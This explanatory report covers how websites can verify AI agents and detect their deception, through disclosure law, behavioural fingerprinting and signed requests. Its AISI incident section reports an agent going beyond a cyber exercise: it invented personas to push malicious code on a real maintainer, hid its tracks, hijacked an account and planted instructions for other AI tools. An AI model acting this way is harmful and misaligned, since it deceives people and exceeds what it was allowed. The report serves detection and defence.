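# Verifying the identity of AI agents and monitoring their behaviour to prevent deception online

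## Ways an AI agent can mislead others, and what can be checked

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to act online with little step-by-step human direction. Agents now buy and sell goods, post on forums, book travel and negotiate prices, both with people and with other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the company or person that runs it, who may be different from both the principal and the developer of the underlying model. Its counterparty is the person, site or other agent it deals with.

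Someone dealing with another party online usually sees only an account name, some messages and an internet connection. Verification means finding out whether that party is a machine, which software it is, who is responsible for it and how it has behaved before. Monitoring means checking its behaviour for signs of deception. Anyone who runs a marketplace, a forum or a booking site has reason to care about both, because at least one agent has already tried to deceive people on a public website without anyone telling it to.

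### The AISI case

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents through a cybersecurity exercise in which each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

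In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, must approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, made up several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, described one persona insisting that the code was safe while another backed up the claim. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and said the same when it returned to the case in October (AISI, 2026).

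Nobody had told the agent to deceive or not to deceive. AISI had seen no clear need to forbid it, because the models' training is meant to keep them within intended limits. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, which may have pushed agents to try other means, but AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. The case is good evidence that an agent can deceive without being told to, but a weak basis for estimating how often agents do so. It involved a few events in one exercise, in configurations that no customer can buy, and AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

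### Four things to mislead about

An agent can mislead others about whether it is a machine, about which agent it is, about whom it acts for and with what authority, and about facts, goods or intentions. The AISI case includes elements of all four.

The invented contributors passed for ordinary users of the site. That matters because a maintainer learns something about what users want when several of them write in, and several messages from one program don't provide that evidence.

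The accounts were also all run by a single agent, which misleads others about which agent they are dealing with. In a Sybil attack, one party opens many identities and presents them as independent. Any system that counts votes, reviews or endorsements is vulnerable to this. A simpler way to mislead others about identity is to use the name of a better-known agent. AISI also found the reverse problem, in which several agents could use the same account. One agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and followed them.

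An agent can mislead others about its principal, for example by writing to a hotel to reserve forty rooms for a firm that has never heard of it. Even if the firm did engage the agent, the agent might ignore its spending limit and make a booking it has no authority to make. The open-source maintainer could not tell that the accounts came from a government test, or that nobody at AISI had approved any contact.

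The last kind of deception concerns what is being offered or the plans of the person offering it. The agent's personas, for example, vouched for malicious code. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research community on autonomous agents, gives a milder example in which an assistant arranges a meeting and other participants misstate their constraints to get a time that suits them. The report also points out that someone can change a decision without lying, by choosing which true facts to disclose. An agent selling a used car might give the correct mileage and service dates but omit that the car was in a flood. A platform that checks statements one at a time would pass that listing.

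### Deception, error and planted instructions

Deception is causing another party to believe something false, in pursuit of a goal, when one has the information that it is false. The last condition separates deception from mistakes, which account for many of the false statements agents make. Investigators can look for evidence of it in records, such as a document the agent read, a figure it computed or an account it opened, without having to settle whether software has beliefs or intentions in the human sense.

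An AI agent might tell a guest that a room has a balcony because the hotel's listing says so. If the listing is out of date, the agent has made an error. If the agent has read the correction and still promises a balcony because balcony rooms sell, it is deceiving the guest. Mirsky and colleagues make the same distinction between failures of reliability and strategic deception.

A third possibility is that an outsider caused the agent to mislead the counterparty. Language models take in instructions and ordinary content through the same channel, so a stranger can hide a command in a web page or a message and the agent may carry it out. This is called prompt injection. The principal and the operator may both be innocent, and the deceiver is whoever wrote the hidden text. (In the AISI case, the agent itself planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to pick up.) The counterparty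 loses the same money in all three situations, so a platform's first job is to stop the transaction. The cause matters afterwards, when the platform has to decide whether to correct a data feed, look for the author of the planted text or act against the agent's operator.

The line is harder to draw in practice than these examples suggest. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the whole incident might be classed as an error. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person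 and the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and separately questioned it directly.

After about four insertions, the model answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers added a section with an instruction in capitals not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that this would harm real people. This result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers also found many bad inferences in Mythos 5's justifications. For instance, it inferred that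 the maintainer was a machine because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, though human programmers use such tools every day.

The agent made up the fake identities, so it had the information that they were not independent people, and the definition applies to them even if the agent was genuinely mistaken about the maintainer. That mistake would affect a separate question, whether the agent had the information that it was hurting someone. For platforms, the experiment also shows that an agent's answer to a direct question about its conduct is weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task, so tests for intent need to look at conduct as well as answers.

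### What a digital signature shows

Many technical checks on an agent's identity or authority use digital signatures. The signer first uses software to generate two linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. For each message, the software uses the private key to calculate another number, the signature, which is sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature is valid for that message.

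A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows why digital signatures work. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Software first converts the message to a number, say 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, then divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the third power to get 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody had altered the message in transit so that it converted to 5, the recipient's calculation would still give 4, and the mismatch would expose the change. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a feasible way to factor with today's computers.

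A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The signature alone does not identify the signer, so a third party has to vouch for the link between the key and a name in a signed statement called a certificate. For secure websites, a certificate authority checks who owns the site and issues the certificate, which the visitor's browser then checks. A signature also does not show that the message is true or that the key's owner still has sole control of the key. Nor does it show that the message is new, so protocols add a date or a one-time number to help detect copies of old messages.

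Identity, authentication, authority and reputation are separate ideas. In the earlier example of an agent seeking hotel rooms for a firm, the agent's identity is that it is the firm's travel agent, and which running copy of that agent it is. Authentication is checking that a message comes from the holder of a particular key or account, for instance by testing the signature against the key the hotel has on file. Authority is what the firm has permitted, and evidence of it has to come from the firm, because an agent cannot enlarge its own permissions by describing them. Reputation is the record of how earlier bookings went. According to Mirsky and colleagues, reputation models combine direct experience with reports from third parties, which gives a dishonest agent a reason to invent witnesses.

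An agent can pass one check and fail another. A trusted agent with a long record may still exceed its authority. An account can also be taken over. Thubron reported that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account that another AI agent had created. From then on, a correct login did not show which agent was using the account.

### Identifiers for agents

The proposal to give each agent its own identifier goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which built on preliminary discussion in two slightly earlier papers. The paper's starting point was that a law may require an operator to disclose that a party is a machine, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does in some situations, without the counterparty learning which machine it is. Existing labels did not solve this problem. An access token for one service does not identify its holder on another, a user account does not distinguish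 between two agents of the same user, and any attacker can copy the name that an agent puts in its requests.

They assign each ID to an instance, which is roughly one running copy of a system with its own user and history, such as a single chat session. They chose instances over models because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, for example if a user has given one of them harmful instructions or an attacker has hijacked it. Each ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in their sample design has one part for the system and one for the instance. The attributes are whatever a counterparty might want to know, such as the developer's published description of the system, certifications, past incidents, or the IDs of other agents that created this instance or that it created. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which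 leads to the maintenance history of that particular plane.

The links between agents matter most for investigations. In one case imagined by Chan and colleagues, a user sets up an agent for scam calls, and that agent creates sub-agents with several operators. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that points back to the original agent, so the police can follow the links to the user. The researchers concede that people could avoid this by choosing operators that issue no IDs or by running the agents themselves.

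An ID is only useful if a counterparty can rely on it, and they name three ways an attacker could interfere:

- Tampering: the attacker changes the ID on its way to the counterparty. The encrypted connections that websites already use protect against this.
- ID spoofing: the attacker writes an ID and passes it off as the work of a trusted author. A digital signature by the real author defends against it.
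- Instance spoofing: the attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The remedy is to bind the ID cryptographically to the particular messages that the instance produces, as some standards for labelling the origin of images already do.

An ID that withstands all three is verifiable in Chan and colleagues' sense, but it may still be wrong. The ID's author may be untrustworthy, a question Chan and colleagues left aside, or may have made a mistake. They give the example of OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the document that described it.

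The paper therefore recommends limited experiments with IDs, especially where agents make large payments or contact people. It also recommends that services continue to serve agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can send. A universal requirement could shut out people who run agents on their own machines. It could also lead to false accusations against innocent users if attackers learned to forge IDs, so the paper warns against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

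A voluntary ID mainly helps honest agents stand out. An agent that invents contributors has no reason to attach an identifier that would link them, and on a site that also serves parties without IDs, its accounts would look like any others. The paper also presents only a design with hypothetical cases and reports no trial. Its distinctions have still held up well, and later techniques such as signed web requests address parts of the same problem.

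### Which check catches what

Two people in the AISI case protected themselves by checking the code. The maintainer reviewed it and rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose. Neither needed to know who had sent it. If the site had identified the sender perfectly, the maintainer would have known whom to block and whom to complain to, which is very useful, but would still have had to read the code to find out whether it was safe. AISI noted that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

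| What the agent misleads about | Check that can catch it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Being a machine | Tests that tell software from people; proof that a human holds the account | Whether the human is honest, or later hands the account to an agent |
| Which agent it is | Signed requests; a verifiable agent ID; signs that several accounts belong to one party | Whether this agent, correctly identified, is telling the truth or has been hijacked |
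| Whom it acts for, and with what authority | A signed grant of authority from the principal, with its limits and expiry date | Whether the principal is honest, and whether what the agent says within its authority is true |
| Facts, goods or intentions | Inspection of the goods; comparison with independent records; monitoring of messages and conduct; past record | Facts that nobody can inspect yet, including what the agent will do next |

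## Telling an agent from a person

A site can most easily learn that a visitor is an agent if the agent's operator discloses it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, looked for such disclosure in 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat assistants that can also take actions, five worked mainly through a web browser, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses to users or third parties by default that it is an AI.

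Some of those 21 agents may still disclose that they are AI. The researchers read public documents and wrote to the developers, but they did not test the agents' behaviour, and they received substantive comments from developers on only four of the 30 entries. Companies that sell agent-building platforms also tend to leave disclosure to the businesses that use them, so two agents built on the same platform can differ. A site therefore can't infer anything from a visitor not identifying itself as an AI.

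An agent can also identify itself to the site's server, in data that people looking at the page never see. With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and its version. An agent's operator can put the agent's name there and publish the internet addresses (IP addresses) its agents connect from, so that a site can check whether a request with that name comes from one of those addresses. Seven of the 30 agents had a published string and address range. Six sent a string like the Chrome browser's from a household or local address, so their requests looked like a person's. The developer of one product, Browser Use, advertised that its agent browses "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which gives a site much stronger evidence of who sent them than a name does.

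### What the law requires

From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act makes exceptions where it would be obvious to reasonably well-informed and observant people that they are dealing with an AI, and for some systems used to detect crime.

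The duty is owed to natural persons, so its wording does not cover a buying agent that deals only with a selling agent. If a hotel employee reads the buying agent's messages, the case for disclosure is stronger, but the provider might argue that it never intended the agent to interact with hotel staff.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, places the duty to disclose on the people who use bots, not on the companies that host them. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. Someone who runs an undisclosed bot only to win arguments on a forum would probably not break this law.

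Some newer state laws apply regardless of intent. Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose this when the consumer clearly asks.

These state laws were written mainly for cases where a business's machine deals with a human customer. A shop that objects to customers' agents not identifying themselves has to rely on other laws, and Amazon tried the one against computer hacking.

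### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's summary of the case, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' accounts in breach of Amazon's terms and without identifying itself as an AI agent. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also claimed Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a normal Chrome browser.

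Perplexity has a commercial reason to want its agent treated as an ordinary visitor, since a site that can recognise an agent can block it. Staufer and colleagues report that the company also argues from principle that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works just like a human assistant. On that view, a shop has no more right to turn away the AI assistant than it has to turn away a customer's secretary. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported that Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to keep agents out because they don't look at advertising.

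On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order later that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). It overturned the order on 4 August.

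The appeal depended on who "accesses" a website under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. According to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. Because the assistant also needs direction from the user, the judges concluded that the user accesses the site with the help of Perplexity's tool. They applied the same reasoning to California's equivalent law, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading.

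This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on agents that act for users, but it may not be final. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported later in August that Amazon had asked the full court to reconsider, and the lawsuit continues in the district court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the holding rests on the facts presented, so a court might rule differently on an agent that acts with less direction from its user. The ruling makes it harder to treat a customer's undisclosed agent as a hacker, but it does not settle whether a site can require agents to identify themselves and close the accounts of customers whose agents don't.

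### Whether people notice

An experiment on Reddit suggests that forums cannot count on their users to spot and report undisclosed agents. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote more than 1,700 comments, some of them in the voice of invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and made it public in April 2025. The researchers decided not to publish the paper after strong objections that the experiment had manipulated people without their consent.

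The absence of complaints is imperfect evidence. Nobody asked the readers to judge which accounts were human, and the forum's rules forbid accusing others of arguing in bad faith, which gave anyone with suspicions a reason to keep quiet. The researchers also reviewed the comments for harmful content, so these accounts had more human supervision than an autonomous agent would. But a moderator relying on user reports would apparently have received none in four months.

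### Why the usual checks fail

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Language models that can interpret images and follow instructions have made CAPTCHAs less effective. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up nine small websites, each with one or more common defences, including two CAPTCHA products and the free tools of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from unwanted traffic. They then asked six agents to visit the sites, and some got past every defence.

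Older automation tools did much worse in the same tests, usually because they could not handle challenges their programmers had not foreseen. CAPTCHAs therefore still block a lot of simple automated traffic. Adding more would also stop some agents, but the researchers warn that it could make a site considerably harder for people to use.

User-agent strings can't reliably distinguish agents from people because the visitor writes them. Even an agent whose developer isn't trying to hide it may send an uninformative string. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many agents run in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome is built on, and so send the same generic string as many people.

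IP addresses help identify agents that connect from data centres, because few human shoppers do. But an agent that runs on its user's computer has the user's address. Agents that run on a company's servers also vary. Fayolle and colleagues checked visitors' addresses against a commercial database, which classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to data centres, but only 1% of those used by another agent, Skyvern. Blocking data centres would stop most visits by ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests and is easy to recognise anyway, but almost none by Skyvern.

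### Typing, scrolling and mouse movements

A site can also run a short script in the page that records when each key is pressed and released, how the page scrolls and where the pointer moves. Together with details of the browser and device, these records form a fingerprint, a set of traits that a site can use to recognise a visitor's software without its cooperation.

Wang and colleagues used such a script to compare people with seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website that no ordinary visitor would find and gave each visitor a separate copy, so they knew who had produced each record. Each trial involved one of three tasks: booking a flight through a long form, finding a product in a shop and adding it to the cart, or reading a forum thread and writing a reply. Each agent completed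 1,000 trials, divided about equally among the tasks, and 56 undergraduates completed another 546 on their own computers. From each trial, the researchers extracted 418 features of the browser and device, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 features of behaviour.

Mouse movement was the clearest sign of an agent. When a person moves the pointer to a button, the browser records a continuous, slightly curved path, but the agents' pointers jumped to where they clicked, with no movement recorded in between.

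The agents also typed differently from the students. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted whole passages of text. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed individual keys, but with average gaps of about 1, 5 and 10 milliseconds. The students' gaps were much longer and varied far more. Some agents also had distinctive habits. Skyvern repeatedly typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one, and Browser Use cleared each field before filling it in, so the browser recorded about twice as many changes to the flight form as with other agents.

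Scrolling distinguished agents from people less clearly. Some agents jumped directly to the part of the page they needed, probably because they read the page's code. Others moved down in short bursts, which fits an agent that looks at one screenshot after another. People generally scrolled further and for longer than agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded people on both measures.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, on 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. For each trial, it had to identify which of the seven agents, or a person, had produced it. They scored it by F1, which combines two proportions: the share of trials given a label that were labelled correctly, and the share of all trials belonging under that label that the classifier found. A perfect score is 1. They also repeated this with one task left out of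 the training and used only for testing.

| Features used | All tasks in training | Flight task new | Shopping task new | Forum task new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and device | 0.822 | – | – | – |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.630 | 0.743 | 0.800 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.932 |

The classifier could tell visitors apart by their behaviour almost perfectly on familiar pages, but much less accurately on a new one. Part of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less when a site only needs to tell agents from people.

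The bottom row of the table, where adding browser and device features seems to solve the problem, is probably too optimistic for a real shop. Those features largely describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all produced the same browser fingerprint on the researchers' Mac, while the students used their own machines, so the classifier could have separated agents from people partly by recognising the laboratory's equipment. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people may well share fingerprints in practice. An agent on a customer's laptop, for example, will often look like the customer in these features.

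Detection also takes time. The score for behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes, and the score for both kinds of features stopped improving after about one. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so a site that used behaviour alone might make its most accurate judgement only after the agent had posted its reply or placed its order.

Finally, the researchers switched on two of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent the agents back to the site. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, whereas FP-Agent had recognised all seven agents. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it had been trained on these agents on the same site. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target AI crawlers and other known bots, and the researchers did not test its paid service. Manus was on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified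 itself. The result is weak evidence about the best commercial detection, but it suggests that small sites can't rely on the free controls to keep agents out.

### Two studies from June 2026

Two more teams published fingerprinting studies in June 2026. Fayolle and colleagues asked how much a site can learn from a single visit without watching behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded behaviour on seven pages designed to bring out differences between agents. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and only two of the six agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it.

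Both teams examined the first message of an encrypted connection, in which a browser lists the encryption methods it supports. The list varies by software. Kang and colleagues also analysed the timing of requests and their headers, the lines of technical information that accompany each request. The table gives accuracy, the share of visits that the classifier labelled correctly.

| | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
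|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | 6 |
| Human baseline | Researchers' own visits from two computers | 30 people using one laptop |
| IP address | 59.6% | – |
| Encryption list | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Headers | Included in the next row | 82.0% |
| Browser and device | 93.1% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% |
| Behaviour | – | 100% |
| All features | 99.3% | 100% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the teams tested different agents and sorted visits into different categories, but both studies found that network information alone was a poor guide. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on a user's computer often sent the same encryption list as the person's own browser. In the other study, the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT agents looked so similar at this level that the classifier could not identify any Gemini run from its encryption list or its headers, although the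 agents' behaviour distinguished them completely.

Fayolle and colleagues found browser and device features much more useful than Wang and colleagues did, possibly because they chose different features. For example, they found that tools differed in how the browser handled permission checks, such as whether a site may send notifications. They also found that modes advertised as hiding automation often made an agent easier to detect, because they gave the browser combinations of settings that real visitors rarely have.

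The findings on behaviour are harder to reconcile. FP-Agent reported that no agent's pointer left a path between clicks and that ChatGPT Agent pasted its text. Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks by the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, which also entered text one character at a time. The two teams tested different products and versions under similar names, and Kang and colleagues' ChatGPT agent ran on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. A site that relied on the first study and treated pasted text as the mark of an OpenAI agent would have missed the agent in the second. Fayolle and colleagues also saw several tools change noticeably within four months. Any classifier of this kind needs regular retraining, and neither June study tested one on later versions of the agents it had learned to recognise.

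### From a test site to a live one

Because most visitors to a live site are people, even a low false alarm rate (the share of people wrongly flagged as agents) can make many of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches every agent but also flags 1% of people. It will flag 1,000 agents and 990 people, so about half of its flags will be wrong.

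None of the three studies can rule out an error rate of 1%. A fifth of the human trials in FP-Agent is about 109. If a classifier makes no mistakes in 109 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. FP-Agent's trials weren't independent, because the same students contributed many of them. For Kang and colleagues' 30 people, the equivalent limit is about 10%.

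The people in these studies were also a narrow group. Someone who dictates messages, navigates with a keyboard because of a disability or lets a password manager fill in forms may produce few key presses and no mouse path. A detector trained on students could flag such people repeatedly, which is worse than flagging a random 1% once. A site should test any detector on its own visitors, including those who use assistive technology, before using it to block anyone.

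Classifiers can also miss agents. All three worked in a closed world, where every visitor belonged to a category the classifier had already seen. A new agent has no category, so the classifier would label it as a familiar agent or as a person. The agents in the experiments were also not trying to imitate people. Kang and colleagues argue that convincing imitation at every level would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this to future work. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents become more humanlike and the signs that identify them today become less reliable.

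Such a script has nothing to record when an agent posts through a site's programming interface, the channel a site offers to other software, because the agent doesn't type, scroll or move a mouse. If a person copies an agent's message into a forum by hand, the fingerprint is human because a human operated the browser. The method would therefore reveal little about an account on r/changemyview whose owner pasted in every comment.

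A site that collects keystroke timings to find agents can also use them to recognise its human customers. Kang and colleagues cite an analysis by Crichton and colleagues of more than 150,000 users, in which people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. The site can reduce this risk by keeping only the classifier's score and deleting the raw recordings.

Given these error rates, a fingerprint is better for deciding when to ask for more evidence than for deciding whom to ban. A booking site that suspects an agent could ask the visitor to declare it, have the account holder confirm the payment, or request a credential showing that a person holds the account. An honest customer using an agent can meet any of these requests in a minute, and a customer flagged by mistake keeps the booking.

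## Checking that an agent is the software it claims to be

A site that can't trust the name in a request can check a signature instead. The main proposal for signing requests is Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is turning into a standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), sets out the version that the group adopted on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, and details may change.

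### How an agent signs a request

Suppose a company runs a booking agent from the address travel-agent.example, and the agent wants to look at a room on hotel.example.

1. The company generates a private key and a public key. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own website. This file is called a key directory.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign, calculates the signature with the private key and adds three headers.
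3. The hotel's server reads in the headers where the directory is, downloads it over an encrypted connection and picks out the right key.
4. The server checks the signature with that key. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

The hotel and the company don't need any earlier contact, which they would if the protocol relied on a shared password. A simplified request looks like this:

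```
GET /rooms/12
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="travel-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
                 created=1790856000;
                 expires=1790856300;
                 keyid="ba3e64";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=abc
```

The first two lines are part of any request and name the page and the site. The label "sig" connects the three new headers, because a request can have more than one signature.

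| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where the hotel can find the agent's public keys |
| Signature-Input | Which parts of the request the agent signed, followed by details of the signature |
| "@authority" | The signature covers the address of the site, here hotel.example |
| "signature-agent" | The signature also covers the address of the keys, so nobody can change it on the way |
| created, expires | Times in seconds since the start of 1970: here noon UTC on 1 October 2026 and five minutes later |
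| keyid | A code calculated from the public key, which tells the hotel which key in the directory to use |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The signature itself, which is much longer in practice |

Sometimes the hotel can't check a signature, for example because the company's website is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such requests as unverified rather than invalid. Otherwise one company's outage would make all its agents look like forgeries at many sites.

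### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at the agent's address signed those parts of the request. If requests from the same address arrive next week with valid signatures, the hotel has good evidence that it is dealing with the same party. It can count, limit or block those requests, as sites already do with IP addresses.

The signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major say this explicitly and leave those questions to the site. A fraudster can register an address that looks like a famous company's, publish a key there and produce valid signatures.

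A signature also doesn't identify the customer. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use it to track that person. One address may therefore represent thousands of customers, so the hotel needs separate evidence of delegation to know whom the agent is acting for.

A careless site can also attribute a valid signature to the wrong agent. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at its own address and sends the hotel a normal signed request, so that the hotel stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives a famous agent's address. If the hotel looks up keys only by their code, it will find the stored key, accept the signature and credit the request to the famous agent. The famous agent's operator can't detect this, because the hotel never contacts the operator's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to store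 each key with the address where they found it.

An attacker might also copy a well-known agent's public key into its own directory. Jonathan Hoyland warned of this at a working group meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025). The attacker can't sign anything with the copied key, but a site could be misled about whose key it is. The draft recommends that a directory's server sign its responses with every key it lists, which an attacker who has only the public key can't do.

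A site can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from a person, an honest agent whose developer hasn't adopted the protocol, or an agent concealing its identity. Meunier and Major say that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

### Copied signatures, stolen keys and new addresses

The signature in the example covers the address of the hotel's website but not the page or the action. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy, perhaps from a server that passes requests along, can attach it to a different request to the same hotel. This is called a replay. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, but an attacker could make many false bookings in that time. An agent can limit the damage by signing more of the request.

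| What the signature covers | What someone can do with a copy before it expires |
|---|---|
| The site's address | Send any request to that site |
| Also the type of request and the page | Send the same type of request to that page, with different content |
| Also the search terms and a digest of the content | Repeat exactly the same request |
| Also a one-time number | Nothing, if the site has recorded the number and refuses to accept it again |

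A digest is a short code calculated from the content, so it changes if anyone alters the content. The draft requires only the first row and the address of the keys, because most automated requests just fetch a page and extra protection adds work. For example, a site that checks one-time numbers must share its list of used numbers among all its servers, or an attacker could use a copied request at each of them. The minimum is probably enough for browsing, but a site should ask for the full set for a booking or a payment. The protocol lets the site refuse a request and specify what the agent must sign.

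A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign new requests. The protocol has no way to tell every site at once to stop accepting a key, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for sites to download the new version. In the draft's sample directory, sites may keep a copy for 24 hours, so they could accept the thief's requests for up to a day after the key is removed.

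An agent can also switch to a new address, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this. If the hotel blocks travel-agent.example for making false bookings, the company can register a new domain, publish a new key and return unrecognised. The agent in the AISI case could have given each of its invented contributors a separate address, and every signature would have been valid. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. To keep dishonest clients out, a site has to make new identities costly, for example by requiring a deposit.

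### Adoption in 2026

At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index signed its requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reported in May 2026 that Google had since begun to test the protocol by signing some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, domain records and user-agent strings for now, because many of its requests are still unsigned.

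Large companies that handle traffic for other sites have moved faster. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, its servers check the signature before a request reaches the customer's site, and the customer chooses whether to allow, delay, challenge or block the agent. Cloudflare runs a programme for signed agents. The partners listed in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* include Block, which develops the open-source agent Goose, and Browserbase, which supplies web browsing to other companies' AI applications.

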